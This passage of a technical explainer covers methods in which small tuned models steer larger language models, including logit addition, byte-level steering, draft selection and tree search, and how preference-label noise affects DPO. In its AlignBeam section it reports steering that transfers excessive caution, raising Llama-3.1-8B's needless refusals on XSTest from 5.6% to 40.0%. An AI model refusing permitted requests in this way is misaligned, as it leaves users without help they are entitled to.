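With the gate, the 4B target beat both plain steering and the tuned 1.7B model on code. It also did better on mathematics, where plain steering already worked, and about the same on following instructions. The mathematics scores in the table above all come from gated steering. The code result suggests that a lack of useful knowledge in the larger models may not fully explain the poor code results from 2024. However, those experiments used a different kind of guide, and nobody has rerun them with the gate.

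The gate does not prevent the opposite error. Suppose the target correctly gives a rare surname a 50% probability, and tuning happened to lower the small model's probability for it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. Even with the gate, the formula would cut the surname's probability to about 0.1%. Setting negative log-ratios to zero for unsupported tokens would prevent this, but it would also stop the guide from suppressing some tokens that tuning had trained it to avoid.

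As an earlier safeguard, *DExperts* kept only the target's most likely tokens, which together made up 90% of its probability, and discarded the rest before applying the log-ratio. That would usually remove the 0.1% token in the example, but it could also block new behaviors that tuning is meant to teach, such as putting the answer after four hash symbols. The support gate allows these because the tuned small model gives them a high probability.

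Mitchell and colleagues tried a filter that left the tuned small model's probabilities unadjusted for all but its most likely tokens. Factual errors per answer fell from 0.300 to 0.289 when those tokens covered 95% of the probability, but rose to 0.352 when they covered 90%. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that the filter helped.

### Models with different vocabularies

The formula adds logits entry by entry, so all three models must use the same vocabulary. If entry 5,000 is "cat" for the guide and "tax" for the target, the sum is meaningless. The small pair normally shares a vocabulary, since one model is a tuned copy of the other, but a target from another family usually has a different one.

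*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by making every model predict the next byte. Computers store text as bytes, and an English letter takes one byte. Simply cutting the text into letters doesn't work, because models learn from whole tokens. After "Hello", OLMo2-1B gives "world" a probability of 3%. After "Hello wor", it gives "ld" only 0.05%, because it learned "world" as a single token and its training data never split the word that way.

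The method lists the valid token sequences that cover the text so far, including those whose last token extends past its end. It then groups the sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group. If the text so far ends in "wor", for example, the sequence "Hello" followed by the single token "world" contributes to the probability that the next letter is "l". Once all three models predict bytes, the steering formula works as before.

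Hayase and colleagues used a tuned and untuned pair of 1B OLMo2 models to steer Llama-3.1-8B, an untuned model from another developer.

| Test | Target alone | Guide alone | Steered target |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| General knowledge | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |

The steered target easily beat both of its sources on arithmetic and knowledge. On open-ended instructions, which come closest to measuring preferences, it only matched the guide. This fits the pattern Mitchell and colleagues found.

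Byte-level steering is slower because an English token in their data averages about 4.5 characters, and the models must produce them one at a time. It works with byte-pair encoding, which most current models use to divide text into tokens, but not with every alternative.

*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) translates between vocabularies instead. At each step, it converts the guide's 50 most likely tokens to text and looks them up in the target's vocabulary. About 12% don't correspond to a single token there, and the default version drops them. The method then takes a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. It doesn't use an untuned small model or a log-ratio, so nothing cancels the guide's weaknesses.

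To limit the damage, AlignBeam usually mixes the models for only the first six tokens, which is often enough to begin a refusal. It produces three of these openings, lets the target model finish each one alone, and uses a small judge model to pick the safest response. Across five target models, the refusal rate for openly harmful requests rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. On one pair of models with matching vocabularies, AlignBeam beat proxy-tuning on five of six safety tests.

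The method also transfers the guide's excessive caution. On XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing 5.6% of requests to 40.0%. Steering only the opening leaves the rest of the answer vulnerable to attack. On a set of more elaborate attacks, the average refusal rate rose by only 1.5 points. AlignBeam is reasonable for adding refusals to a model that has few, but byte-level steering is better for transferring broader preferences because it keeps the subtraction.

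### What steering costs to run

Generating each steered token requires running three models instead of one. In Yang and colleagues' tests on a single graphics card, the 4B target produced 5,600 tokens per second alone and 2,400 with steering, so an answer of the same length took 2.3 times as long. Training the target on its own steered answers removes this slowdown, because the target can then run without the guide.

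The relative overhead is smaller when the target is much larger than the guide. Two 1.7B models have almost as many weights as a 4B target, whereas two 7B models add only a fifth to a 70B target. When Liu and colleagues ran the three models in turn, they measured a slowdown of about 2.4 times for their 13B target and 1.5 times for their 70B target. Running the models at the same time on separate processors was about as fast as running a directly tuned model, but it required three processors instead of one.

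Mitchell and colleagues sped up steering by adapting speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together. The tuned 7B model drafts eight tokens, and the two untuned models then process the block in a single pass. The program calculates what the steered model would have written and keeps the drafted tokens up to the first mismatch. The output is the same as with ordinary steering, but speed rose from 6.0 to 13.8 tokens per second. A 70B model alone generated 9.3 tokens per second, though it could also have used speculative decoding.

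## Letting the small model choose among the large model's drafts

A developer can let the target write several drafts as usual, score them with the small pair and keep the one with the highest log-ratio. Unlike adding the log-ratio to the target's logits, this leaves the target's token probabilities unchanged, so a bad ratio between two tiny probabilities can't push a nonsensical token into the answer. The basic version of the method needs only text from the target.

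### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N is the simplest version:

1. Sample N complete answers from the target.
2. Compute each answer's log-ratio with the small pair.
3. Return the answer with the highest log-ratio.

When a small model scores a large model's drafts, most of the added time goes to writing N answers instead of one. Scoring is faster than writing because a model can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once. When Yuan and colleagues timed best-of-N with an 8B pair, scoring added 22% to the time spent generating the drafts with a 70B target, but 142% with an 8B target.

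They also measured how much the choice helped on 500 mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct solved 63.2% with a single attempt. Picking from four attempts with the 8B log-ratio raised this to 71.8%, and picking from 64 raised it only to 72.2%. Picking from four attempts by their probability under the 8B model before its reward training already gave 69.6%, so about three quarters of the gain didn't depend on that training. The training mattered more for a weak target, Mistral-7B, which solved 9.6% alone. With 64 attempts, the 8B model raised this to 18.4% before training and 28.8% after. A developer testing a new guide should run the same control, since the gain from several attempts and a crude filter can be mistaken for good guidance.

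### Choosing one chunk at a time

Best-of-N fails if no single draft is good from beginning to end. Suppose a good answer has four chunks, and the target has a 10% chance of writing each one, given the ones before it. It will write the whole answer in one of every 10,000 drafts on average, so a set of 16 drafts will include it about 0.16% of the time. If the program instead samples 16 versions of each chunk, and the guide always picks the right one when it appears, it will complete the answer about 44% of the time.

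Zhou and colleagues apply this idea in chunk-level beam search, which has three settings: the number of drafts to keep (W), the number of continuations to sample for each (K), and the number of tokens in a chunk (L).

1. Start with W copies of the prompt.
2. Have the target write K continuations of L tokens for each copy, which gives W × K candidates.
3. Compute each candidate's log-ratio from the start of the answer to the end of the new chunk.
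4. Keep the W candidates with the highest log-ratios and discard the rest.
5. Continue the kept drafts in the same way until all of them are finished, then return the one with the highest log-ratio.

In this example round, W = 2 and K = 2. The previous round left draft A with a log-ratio of 1.2 and draft B with 0.8.

| Candidate | Log-ratio so far | New chunk | Total | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
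| A, first continuation | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | No |
| A, second continuation | 1.2 | +0.3 | 1.5 | No |
| B, first continuation | 0.8 | +1.1 | 1.9 | Yes |
| B, second continuation | 0.8 | +0.9 | 1.7 | Yes |

Draft A drops out even though it began the round ahead. With W = 1, the program would have discarded B a round earlier and never found the two best candidates. But both surviving drafts now begin with B's text, so the search can't undo a mistake in that opening. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a related problem, beam collapse, in searches that use a token-level reward. It also reports that keeping more drafts doesn't always improve the answer.

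With W = 1 and a chunk long enough to hold the whole answer, the method is the same as best-of-N. If chunks are one token long and the candidates include the entire vocabulary, it searches for whatever text the small pair scores highest, and the target has no influence. Sampling a limited number of chunks from the target keeps the answer close to what the target would normally write, so the method doesn't have to calculate a KL penalty.

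### How selection compared with logit addition

Zhou and colleagues called this search "weak-to-strong search" when a small model guides a larger one. They tested it in 2024 on models that are now several generations old, but they compared it directly with logit addition.

The first experiments used a "gold" reward model in place of the human judge, so the preference the guide was supposed to pass on was known exactly. One gold model rewarded positive film reviews, and the other rewarded good summaries of Reddit posts. Each gold model labeled pairs of answers, and GPT-2 (124 million weights), tuned on those labels with DPO, then steered four larger models. Chunk search used W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5, and best-of-N used 16 drafts to match.

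On summaries, chunk search clearly beat both best-of-N and logit addition, and nearly matched direct tuning of the large models. Most of the targets already summarised better than the guide. On film reviews, logit addition with a guidance strength of 4 did best and chunk search came second. Zhou and colleagues suggest that making a review positive mostly requires changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", which logit addition handles well. A good summary depends on which points it includes, and choosing between longer passages can capture that. The best search settings fit this explanation. Reviews improved most when the search used short chunks and kept one draft, while summaries did better when it used medium-length chunks and kept eight.

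Logit addition had an advantage in the comparison because it used the best of five strengths, while chunk search ran at one fixed setting. This makes the result on summaries more convincing. However, only two of the targets shared GPT-2's vocabulary, so the direct comparison covers only models with 774 million and 1.5 billion weights.

The second set of experiments used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4-turbo compares each answer with one of its own, and a statistical correction removes the advantage of longer answers. The guides were two 7B pairs, Zephyr and Tulu, whose tuned models won 13.2% and 9.5% of comparisons. The table gives win rates with the Zephyr pair as the guide.

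| Target | Alone | Logit addition | Best-of-N | Chunk search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2% | 15.5% | 17.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | not possible | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | not possible | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0% | not possible | 19.6% | 20.1% |

Chunk search improved all five targets with both guides, but much of the benefit came from choosing among whole answers. Best-of-4, which does only that, accounts for 2.2 of the 3.5 points gained by Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 3.6 of the 4.1 gained by GPT-3.5. The remaining half-point for GPT-3.5 is too small to mean much on 805 prompts. Chunking mattered more with the Tulu guide, where best-of-4 raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct to only 36.0% and chunk search raised it to 39.1%.

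Preference tuning raised the Tulu model's own win rate only from 9.0% to 9.5%, yet the Tulu guide surprisingly improved Llama-3-70B-Instruct more than the Zephyr guide did. This is another reason not to judge a guide by its own score.

These win rates show which answers GPT-4-turbo preferred, and a model grader may favour answers that resemble its own. Two reward models also ranked chunk search above the alternatives in nearly every case, but they also predict preferences rather than check facts. An answer can win through better layout or tone without being more accurate. Zhou and colleagues left open whether their search helps on tasks with checkable answers. Yuan and colleagues' mathematics results suggest that best-of-N helps on such tasks, but their work didn't test chunk search.

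### Going back to earlier drafts

Chunk search never returns to a draft once it has discarded it. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, replaced it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to decide which moves to examine further. The program stores every unfinished draft as a branch of a tree and repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the prompt, follow the branches with the highest priority until reaching a draft that has no continuations yet.
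2. Have the target write K continuations of that draft.
3. Score each one by the small pair's log-ratio for the whole text so far.
4. Update the earlier branches on that path, giving each one the best score found anywhere beyond it.

Game-playing programs usually average the scores in the last step, because an opponent can block the best line of play. A text generator has no opponent and needs only one good answer, so the highest score matters more. In tests with two targets, averaging gave worse results.

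The priority of a branch is:

R + c · P · √N_parent / (1 + N) · (1 + w · H)

R is the branch's score. P is the target's average probability per token for the chunk, N is the number of visits to the branch, and N_parent is the number of visits to the draft it continues. H is the entropy of the target's next-token probabilities, which is higher when the target is less certain. The developer sets c and w. Suppose c = 1 and w = 0.5, and two branches, both with P = 0.4 and H = 1, continue a draft that has four visits. One branch has a score of 1.5 and three visits, so its priority is 1.8. The other has a score of 1.2 but no visits, so its priority is 2.4 and the program explores it next.

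When the search ends, the program takes finished answers from the most promising branches and returns the one with the highest log-ratio.

With a GPT-2 guide, tree search beat chunk search on all eight targets for film reviews and on seven of eight for summaries. Llama-3-8B's average reward for summaries was 1.57 alone, 1.89 with chunk search and 2.19 with tree search, compared with 0.12 for the tuned GPT-2. But for each target, Ding and colleagues report tree search's best result from several settings and chunk search's result from only one setting, so part of tree search's lead may come from tuning.

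The results on instruction following were more mixed. Ding and colleagues used a pair of 1B models to guide eight target models with 7B or 8B parameters, and scored the answers with two reward models. Tree search did best in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Chunk search did best in the other four, all on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

With a 0.5B pair, chunk search did worse than no guidance in 11 of 16 comparisons. Best-of-N did worse in four and tree search in three. Best-of-N used the same pair, so the scores for finished answers were still somewhat useful. Chunk search also depends on scores for unfinished answers, and it can't recover a partial answer it wrongly discarded.

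Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, explain why those scores can be unreliable. Training on whole answers constrains only the sum of the token scores, and many ways of dividing that sum among the tokens fit the training data equally well. The partial sum still predicts the pair's own final score, but that score may be wrong for text unlike the training answers. They trained several kinds of guide on mathematics and tested them on ProcessBench, where a guide has to locate the wrong step in a solution written in an unfamiliar format. A 0.6B log-ratio trained with DPO scored 27.8 out of 100. Training the same model to predict success from every point in an answer raised the score to 39.1, while its accuracy in choosing among finished answers rose only from 26.3% to 28.1%. At 8B, the two ProcessBench scores were much closer, at 42.4 and 45.6.

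A very small pair is therefore safer for choosing among finished answers than for discarding unfinished ones. If the task has checkable answers, a developer can also train the guide on unfinished text. Gao and colleagues found that weighting early points more heavily helped the guide find errors, while weighting late points more heavily helped it choose among finished answers.

### Letting the small model write the opening

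In the methods above, the guide chooses among the target's drafts. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents Weak-to-Strong Decoding, in which a small tuned model writes the opening of an answer and the target writes the rest. An untuned model rarely begins an answer the way an assistant would, but it can usually continue in that style once the answer has started. Song and colleagues measured how predictable good answers were to large untuned models and found that predictability improved most over the first few tokens.

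The target decides when to take over:

1. The small model drafts up to 512 tokens.
2. The target computes the probability it would have given to each drafted token.
3. The program averages these probabilities over six tokens at a time, using the geometric mean, and cuts the draft where the average first reaches 0.8.
4. The target continues from there.

Song and colleagues tuned a 3B model on preferences for about 31,000 prompts and used it with untuned 27B and 70B target models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3.1-70B's win rate rose from 2.5% to 23.7%, and Gemma-2-27B's rose from 3.3% to 23.3%. Best-of-N reached only 5.7% and 5.2%, although it used the same 8B reward model that had labelled the 3B model's training data. Generation took about as long per token as with the target alone, because the small model wrote part of the answer. But the 3B model had also learned from answers by tuned 27B and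 70B models, so the method still depended partly on large-scale tuning.

The gains seem to come mostly from style. In a sample of 100 answers, the target took over partway through a detailed answer in 57 cases and during the small model's analysis of the question in 33. Song and colleagues conclude that the target continued in the helpful style of the opening. Their arithmetic results also show that the opening transfers little ability. The 3B model solved 77.3% of school arithmetic problems and Gemma-2-2B solved 33.6%, but Gemma-2-2B solved only 39.1% when the 3B model wrote its openings. The large targets lost no accuracy on arithmetic or code.

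Win rates rose when stricter handover rules let the small model write more of each answer, so some of the gain may reflect the small model's own writing. The method also has no subtraction step to cancel gaps in the small model's knowledge, so any false statement it writes in the opening becomes part of the answer. The method suits a target model that has the knowledge but doesn't yet write like an assistant.

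### When to choose selection

The choice depends first on what access the developer has to the target.

| Method | What the target must provide | Text the target writes |
|---|---|---|
| Logit addition | Scores for possible next tokens | One answer |
| Best-of-N | Finished answers | N answers |
| Chunk search | Continuations of unfinished text | About W × K answers |
| Tree search | Continuations and token probabilities | Depends on the number of rounds |
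| Weak-to-Strong Decoding | Continuations and probabilities for supplied text | Less than one answer |

If a closed service accepts a prompt and returns only a finished answer, best-of-N is the only option in the table that works. Chunk search also works if the service can continue unfinished text, but the developer may have to pay for it to reread the text each round, so Zhou and colleagues used 100-token chunks with GPT-3.5 instead of 30-token ones.

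Selection also works when the guide and target have different vocabularies, because the program can turn each draft into plain text and then into the guide's tokens. This advantage used to be decisive, but the byte-level method of Hayase and colleagues has reduced it.

When both approaches are possible, logit addition needs much less computation, because it runs all three models over one answer while best-of-N runs them over N answers. The user might not wait N times as long for best-of-N, since the target can write its drafts in parallel and the small models can score each one in a single pass. Limiting selection to the opening reduces the computation. AlignBeam, the method of Chawla and colleagues, achieved about 80% of its safety gain with one opening, using roughly twice the computation of the target alone. Its default setup, with three openings and a judge model, achieved the full gain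 with about five times the computation. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) instead varies the number of drafts during the answer while keeping the total computation fixed.

For a target model that already follows instructions well, best-of-4 is a sensible place to start. It is simple, it captured much of the benefit in several of the AlpacaEval tests, and it does not rely on scores for unfinished text. Chunk search is worth adding if it beats best-of-N on the developer's own task with the same number of drafts.

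Selection can only return answers that the target samples, and best-of-N can multiply the probability of any answer by at most N. If the target writes an acceptable answer 1% of the time, four drafts will include one in about 4% of cases and 16 drafts in about 15%. This probably explains why best-of-N helped so little with the untuned 70B model in Song and colleagues' tests. Sampling more drafts also gives the guide more chances to pick one that it overrates, a problem that *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) reports for a weak reward model guiding a stronger target. Logit addition is the better choice when the target seldom does what the developer wants, because it can make a rare behaviour common. For example, it got targets to put the answer after four hash symbols.

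## Which kinds of label noise leave the signal usable

Adding the log-ratio and choosing among drafts both depend on what the guide learned from its preference labels, and some of those labels are wrong. *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that found 20–40% of preferences incorrect or ambiguous, whether the judges were people or language models. Whether a guide is usable depends on the pattern of these errors as well as their rate. A guide can learn the right preferences even when 30% of its labels are flipped at random, but it can learn the wrong ones from far fewer errors if they are all biased in the same direction.

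Judges' votes should split on close pairs, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and the split shows the guide that the answers are close. Noise means errors on top of this, and it takes four main forms:

- Random flips reverse every label with the same probability, whatever the answers contain.
- Class-dependent flips happen more often when the correct label points one way than when it points the other.
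- Flips on close pairs become more likely as the two rewards get closer.
- Systematic error follows a feature of the answers, such as length, and always favours the same side.

### Random flips

Let ε be the flip rate and Δr the true margin, which is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B. The recorded label favours A if the judge preferred A and no flip occurred, or if the judge preferred B and a flip did:

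P(label favours A) = (1 − ε) · σ(Δr) + ε · (1 − σ(Δr)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(Δr)

If ε is below one half, the probability that a label favours A is above one half whenever A is truly better, so the noise preserves the sign of the preference but shrinks the margin. With ε = 0.2 and a true margin of 2, judges prefer A 88% of the time, but only 73% of the labels favour A. A guide fitted to these labels without correcting for noise learns a margin of log(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. Even if A were infinitely better, only 80% of the labels would favour it, so the fitted margin cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 here.

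| True margin | Fitted, ε = 0.1 | Fitted, ε = 0.2 | Fitted, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| Upper limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Label noise shrinks large margins the most. At ε = 0.2, doubling the guidance strength would restore a margin of 2 almost exactly but bring a margin of 5 back only to 2.7. This uneven shrinkage matters more for logit addition, which uses the size of the log-ratio, than for best-of-N, which uses only the ranking.

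The margins also no longer add up. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, the labels imply a margin of 0.99 for each of those pairs but only 1.32 for A against C, rather than 1.98. Because the guide gives each answer a single score, it can only approximate these three margins.

More data helps when labels are flipped at random. A flip rate of ε multiplies the distance between the share of labels favoring one response and 50% by 1 − 2ε, and the number of labels needed to detect that distance grows with its inverse square. The data requirement therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a corrected version of DPO in a simplified model. A developer who would need 10,000 clean pairs needs about 28,000 at a 20% flip rate and 250,000 at 40%.

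The amount of label noise a guide can tolerate also depends on how clearly its internal representations separate examples with opposite labels. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) trained Llama models to recognise statements that express a given behaviour, and flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy withstood a higher flip rate on the behaviour with the wider separation. Of the three models they compared, the 3B model had the narrowest separation and the worst accuracy on both behaviours. A small guide may therefore need cleaner labels than a large model, although a single 3B model is weak evidence.

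Label noise can damage a reward model more than its accuracy shows. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models with 86 million and 2 billion weights, trained on conversations with 0–50% of the labels swapped. The smaller model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% swapped, but its average margin fell steadily as swaps increased. At 50%, the labels contain no information about preferences, yet the model ranked answers by length rather than randomly. A guide trained on useless labels can therefore still push the target in a definite direction.

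### Flip rates that differ by class

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), studied the case where the flip rate depends on the true label. Suppose a judge marks single answers right or wrong. Let ρ₊ be the chance that it marks a right answer wrong, ρ₋ the chance that it marks a wrong answer right, and η the chance that a given answer is right. Then:

P(marked right) = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · η

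The chance that an answer is marked "right" rises with η, its chance of being right, as long as ρ₊ (the rate at which right answers are marked wrong) and ρ₋ (the rate at which wrong answers are marked right) add up to less than 1. The noise then preserves the ranking of answers but moves the cut-off. With ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.3, an answer with a 40% chance of being right is marked "right" 54% of the time, so a filter that accepts everything above 50% would accept it even though it is probably wrong. A guide that only picks the best of several drafts is unaffected because it uses only the ranking.

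Language models that judge other models tend to err mostly by endorsing wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), this mistake accounted for at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 test conditions.

When judges compare two answers, the class can be the position of the better one. Suppose a judge errs 5% of the time when the better answer comes first and 25% when it comes second. If the order is random, the errors average out to random flips at 15%. But if the developer always shows a new model's answer first, a model whose answers are better 40% of the time gets 53% of the labels, and the guide learns to prefer it. Shuffling the order is easy and makes the noise much less harmful.

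### Flips on close pairs

People make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. Im and Li model this by dividing the true margin Δr by a number ω, so that the label favours A with probability σ(Δr/ω). With ω = 2, a margin of 2 produces labels that favour A 73% of the time, as with 20% random flips. But a margin of 5 shrinks only to 2.5, whereas the random flips reduce it to 1.36.

This is the mildest of the four. All margins shrink by the same factor, but they still add up and have no upper limit. Doubling the guidance strength exactly reverses the shrinkage. The developer has to find the right strength by experiment anyway, because the scale of the rewards can't be determined from a tuned and untuned pair. The main drawback is the need for more data, up to about four times as much when ω = 2.

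In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), win rates for a variant of DPO fell as uniform label flips increased, but the method was robust to flips concentrated on close pairs.

### Systematic error

Suppose answer A is longer than answer B but its reward is lower by 1 (Δr = −1), so judges should choose A 27% of the time. If the judges also add 1.5 to A's score for its length, the margin becomes +0.5 and they choose A 62% of the time, so the guide learns to prefer the worse answer.

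More labels only increase the guide's confidence in the wrong preference. The share favouring the longer answer would usually fall between 53% and 72% with 100 labels, and between 61% and 63% with 10,000. The correct figure is 27%, but it could not be worked out from either set of labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, prove a related result for a simplified regression problem. If a rare group makes up different shares of the weak teacher's and the student's training data, the student can fail to improve on the teacher even with unlimited labels.

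The bonus adds 1.5 to the longer answer's score, so it reverses a preference only when that answer is worse by less than 1.5. A longer answer that is worse by 3 still loses by 1.5, and one that is better by 1 wins by 2.5. The guide can score well on a test made up of clear cases while ranking many close pairs wrongly. It will also favour length in every answer it steers, and stronger guidance or a wider search will increase this bias.

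### What the corrections need

Natarajan and colleagues correct for flips by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For each example, they combine the loss under the recorded label with the loss under the opposite label, using the two flip rates, so that the average over flips equals the loss on clean labels. Robust DPO, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, applies this idea to preferences with a single flip rate:

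robust loss = [ (1 − ε) · L(label as recorded) − ε · L(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Here L is the ordinary DPO loss, −log σ(fitted margin). At a fitted margin of 2, L is 0.13 for the correct label and 2.13 for the flipped one. With ε = 0.2, the robust loss is −0.54 when the recorded label is correct and 2.79 when it is flipped. The average of these two values, weighted 80% and 20%, is 0.13, the same as the loss on clean data.

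Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, looks almost the same but adds the second term:

conservative loss = (1 − ε) · L(label as recorded) + ε · L(label reversed)

Conservative DPO uses label smoothing, a standard way to make a model less confident. Once the guide gives a recorded label a probability of 1 − ε, training stops raising that probability, which limits how closely the guide fits an individual wrong label. But smoothing also shrinks margins that label flips have already shrunk. In the example with a true margin of 2, flips reduce the fitted margin to 0.99 and conservative DPO reduces it further to 0.56, while robust DPO restores it to 2.

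Those figures assume unlimited data. With only one label per pair, it is unwise to train for long with robust DPO. Ordinary DPO pushes the guide less on a pair as the guide fits that pair's label better. Robust DPO adds a constant push of ε/(1 − 2ε), or a third when ε = 0.2, so it keeps pushing the guide toward flipped labels as well as correct ones.

Both DPO corrections need an estimate of ε, and the loss of Natarajan and colleagues needs ρ₊ and ρ₋. In practice, developers try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data. This works for random flips even if the held-out labels are noisy too, because the noise lowers a better guide's score but, on average, not below a worse guide's. It fails for systematic error, because the held-out labels contain the same bias, so the guide that has learned that bias best gets the advantage.

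Robust DPO can make a bias worse. If a developer mistakes the length bias above for random label flips at a 20% rate, the correction raises the false margin from 0.5 to 0.87.

Some newer methods try to work out which labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents flipping-aware DPO, which trains a second model to predict how likely each pair's label is to be flipped, using features such as length. The developer has to choose features that capture what causes the errors. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) presents RW-DPO, which gives less weight to labels that the partly trained guide strongly contradicts, and can reverse them. This requires a guide that is already mostly right. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) instead trains for the worst case over a family of plausible reward models, which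 helps only if at least one of them lacks the bias.

### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 pairs of film reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. They scored the model's reviews with the reward model that had supplied the true preferences. The average score was 0.99 after training on clean labels. With flipped labels, it was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO. The task was easy because they had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards, but the result confirms that the signal can remain usable at a very high rate of random flips.

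Luo and colleagues ran a harder test, following the benchmark in *PLC-DPO* (2026), which presents another method for detecting wrong labels. They trained a 1.5B model on 19,852 general-purpose comparisons with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random, and gave robust and conservative DPO the exact flip rate. A separate 8B reward model compared the answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well.

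| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO did worse than no correction at every flip rate, as the double shrinkage would suggest. Robust DPO recovered only part of the loss. Flipping labels hardly affected the two newer methods, but they also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so robustness to the flips explains only part of their lead. The original comparisons may already have contained errors.

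RW-DPO succeeded even though it reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. Its performance depends on how well the guide is trained. When the guide was trained for one pass through the data instead of two, RW-DPO's win rate was only 39.3%, though this was still higher than the older methods achieved.

These experiments measured the small model's own answers. If training on noisy labels only weakens the model's preferences, its answers get worse, but a developer who uses it to steer a larger model can compensate by increasing the guidance strength. The drop in win rate may therefore overstate how much noise reduces the small model's usefulness for steering.

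Xu and colleagues tested label errors that depend on features of the answers. They selected pairs with a formula based on length, predictability and reward margin, then reversed the label of every selected pair. The table shows how often a 1B model ranked pairs correctly on clean test data from HH_Golden, a set of conversations in which the better answer is usually obvious.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
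|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 58.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 99.2% | 93.2% | 82.5% | 73.3% | 60.9% |
| Robust DPO | 96.8% | 96.7% | 87.8% | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 98.8% |

When 40% of the labels were wrong, DPO scored 58.6%, close to the 60% that a model would score if it learned every reversal perfectly. It apparently learned the reversed preferences about as well as the correct ones. Neither correction based on a single flip rate made much difference when 30% or 40% of the labels were wrong. Flipping-aware DPO did far better, although the test favored it. Its flip model used only length, but it had the same mathematical form as the formula used to choose the flips. The benefit would probably be smaller for someone who doesn't know what causes the errors.

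### Telling the four apart

A single label is weak evidence about whether it has flipped. Luo and colleagues show that if a flip is as likely as not, even someone who knows the true margin and makes the best possible guess will be wrong 27% of the time when the margin is 1, and 5% when it is 3. A developer therefore has to look for patterns across many pairs, and the most direct way is to relabel a sample:

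1. Draw several hundred pairs at random from the training data.
2. Have several careful judges compare each pair, with the answers in random order and the original label hidden.
3. Use the split in their votes to estimate each pair's margin. The guide's own margins are unsuitable, because it learned them from the labels under test.
4. Plot how often the original label disagrees with the majority against margin, difference in length, and topic.

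Disagreement will be high for near-ties even with perfect labels, so clear pairs are the most informative. With 20% random flips, about 20% of labels are wrong even at a margin of 5, compared with under 8% for flips on close pairs with ω = 2.

| Pattern of disagreement | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as the margin grows, then levels off well above zero | Random flips | Collect more data, or use robust DPO with the measured rate |
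| Depends on the position or class of the better answer | Class-dependent flips | Shuffle positions, or correct with two rates |
| Falls almost to zero on clear pairs | Flips on close pairs | Collect more data and adjust the guidance strength |
| Much higher when the shorter answer is better | Systematic error | Relabel, balance the lengths, or model the bias |

The plot of disagreement against difference in length needs to separate labels that wrongly favour the longer answer from those that wrongly favour the shorter one. The total alone can make a preference for long answers look like general carelessness about them. A simple check is to look at near-ties, where unbiased labels should favour the longer answer about half the time. A bonus of 1.5 for the longer answer would raise that to 82%. The same check works for topic, tone or layout.

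With 500 relabelled pairs and 20% disagreement, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. Splitting the pairs into five groups raises it to about 8 points within each group, so a sample of this size will reveal only large differences between groups. If several patterns are present at once, as may happen, it makes sense to deal with systematic error first, because robust DPO would amplify whatever bias remains.

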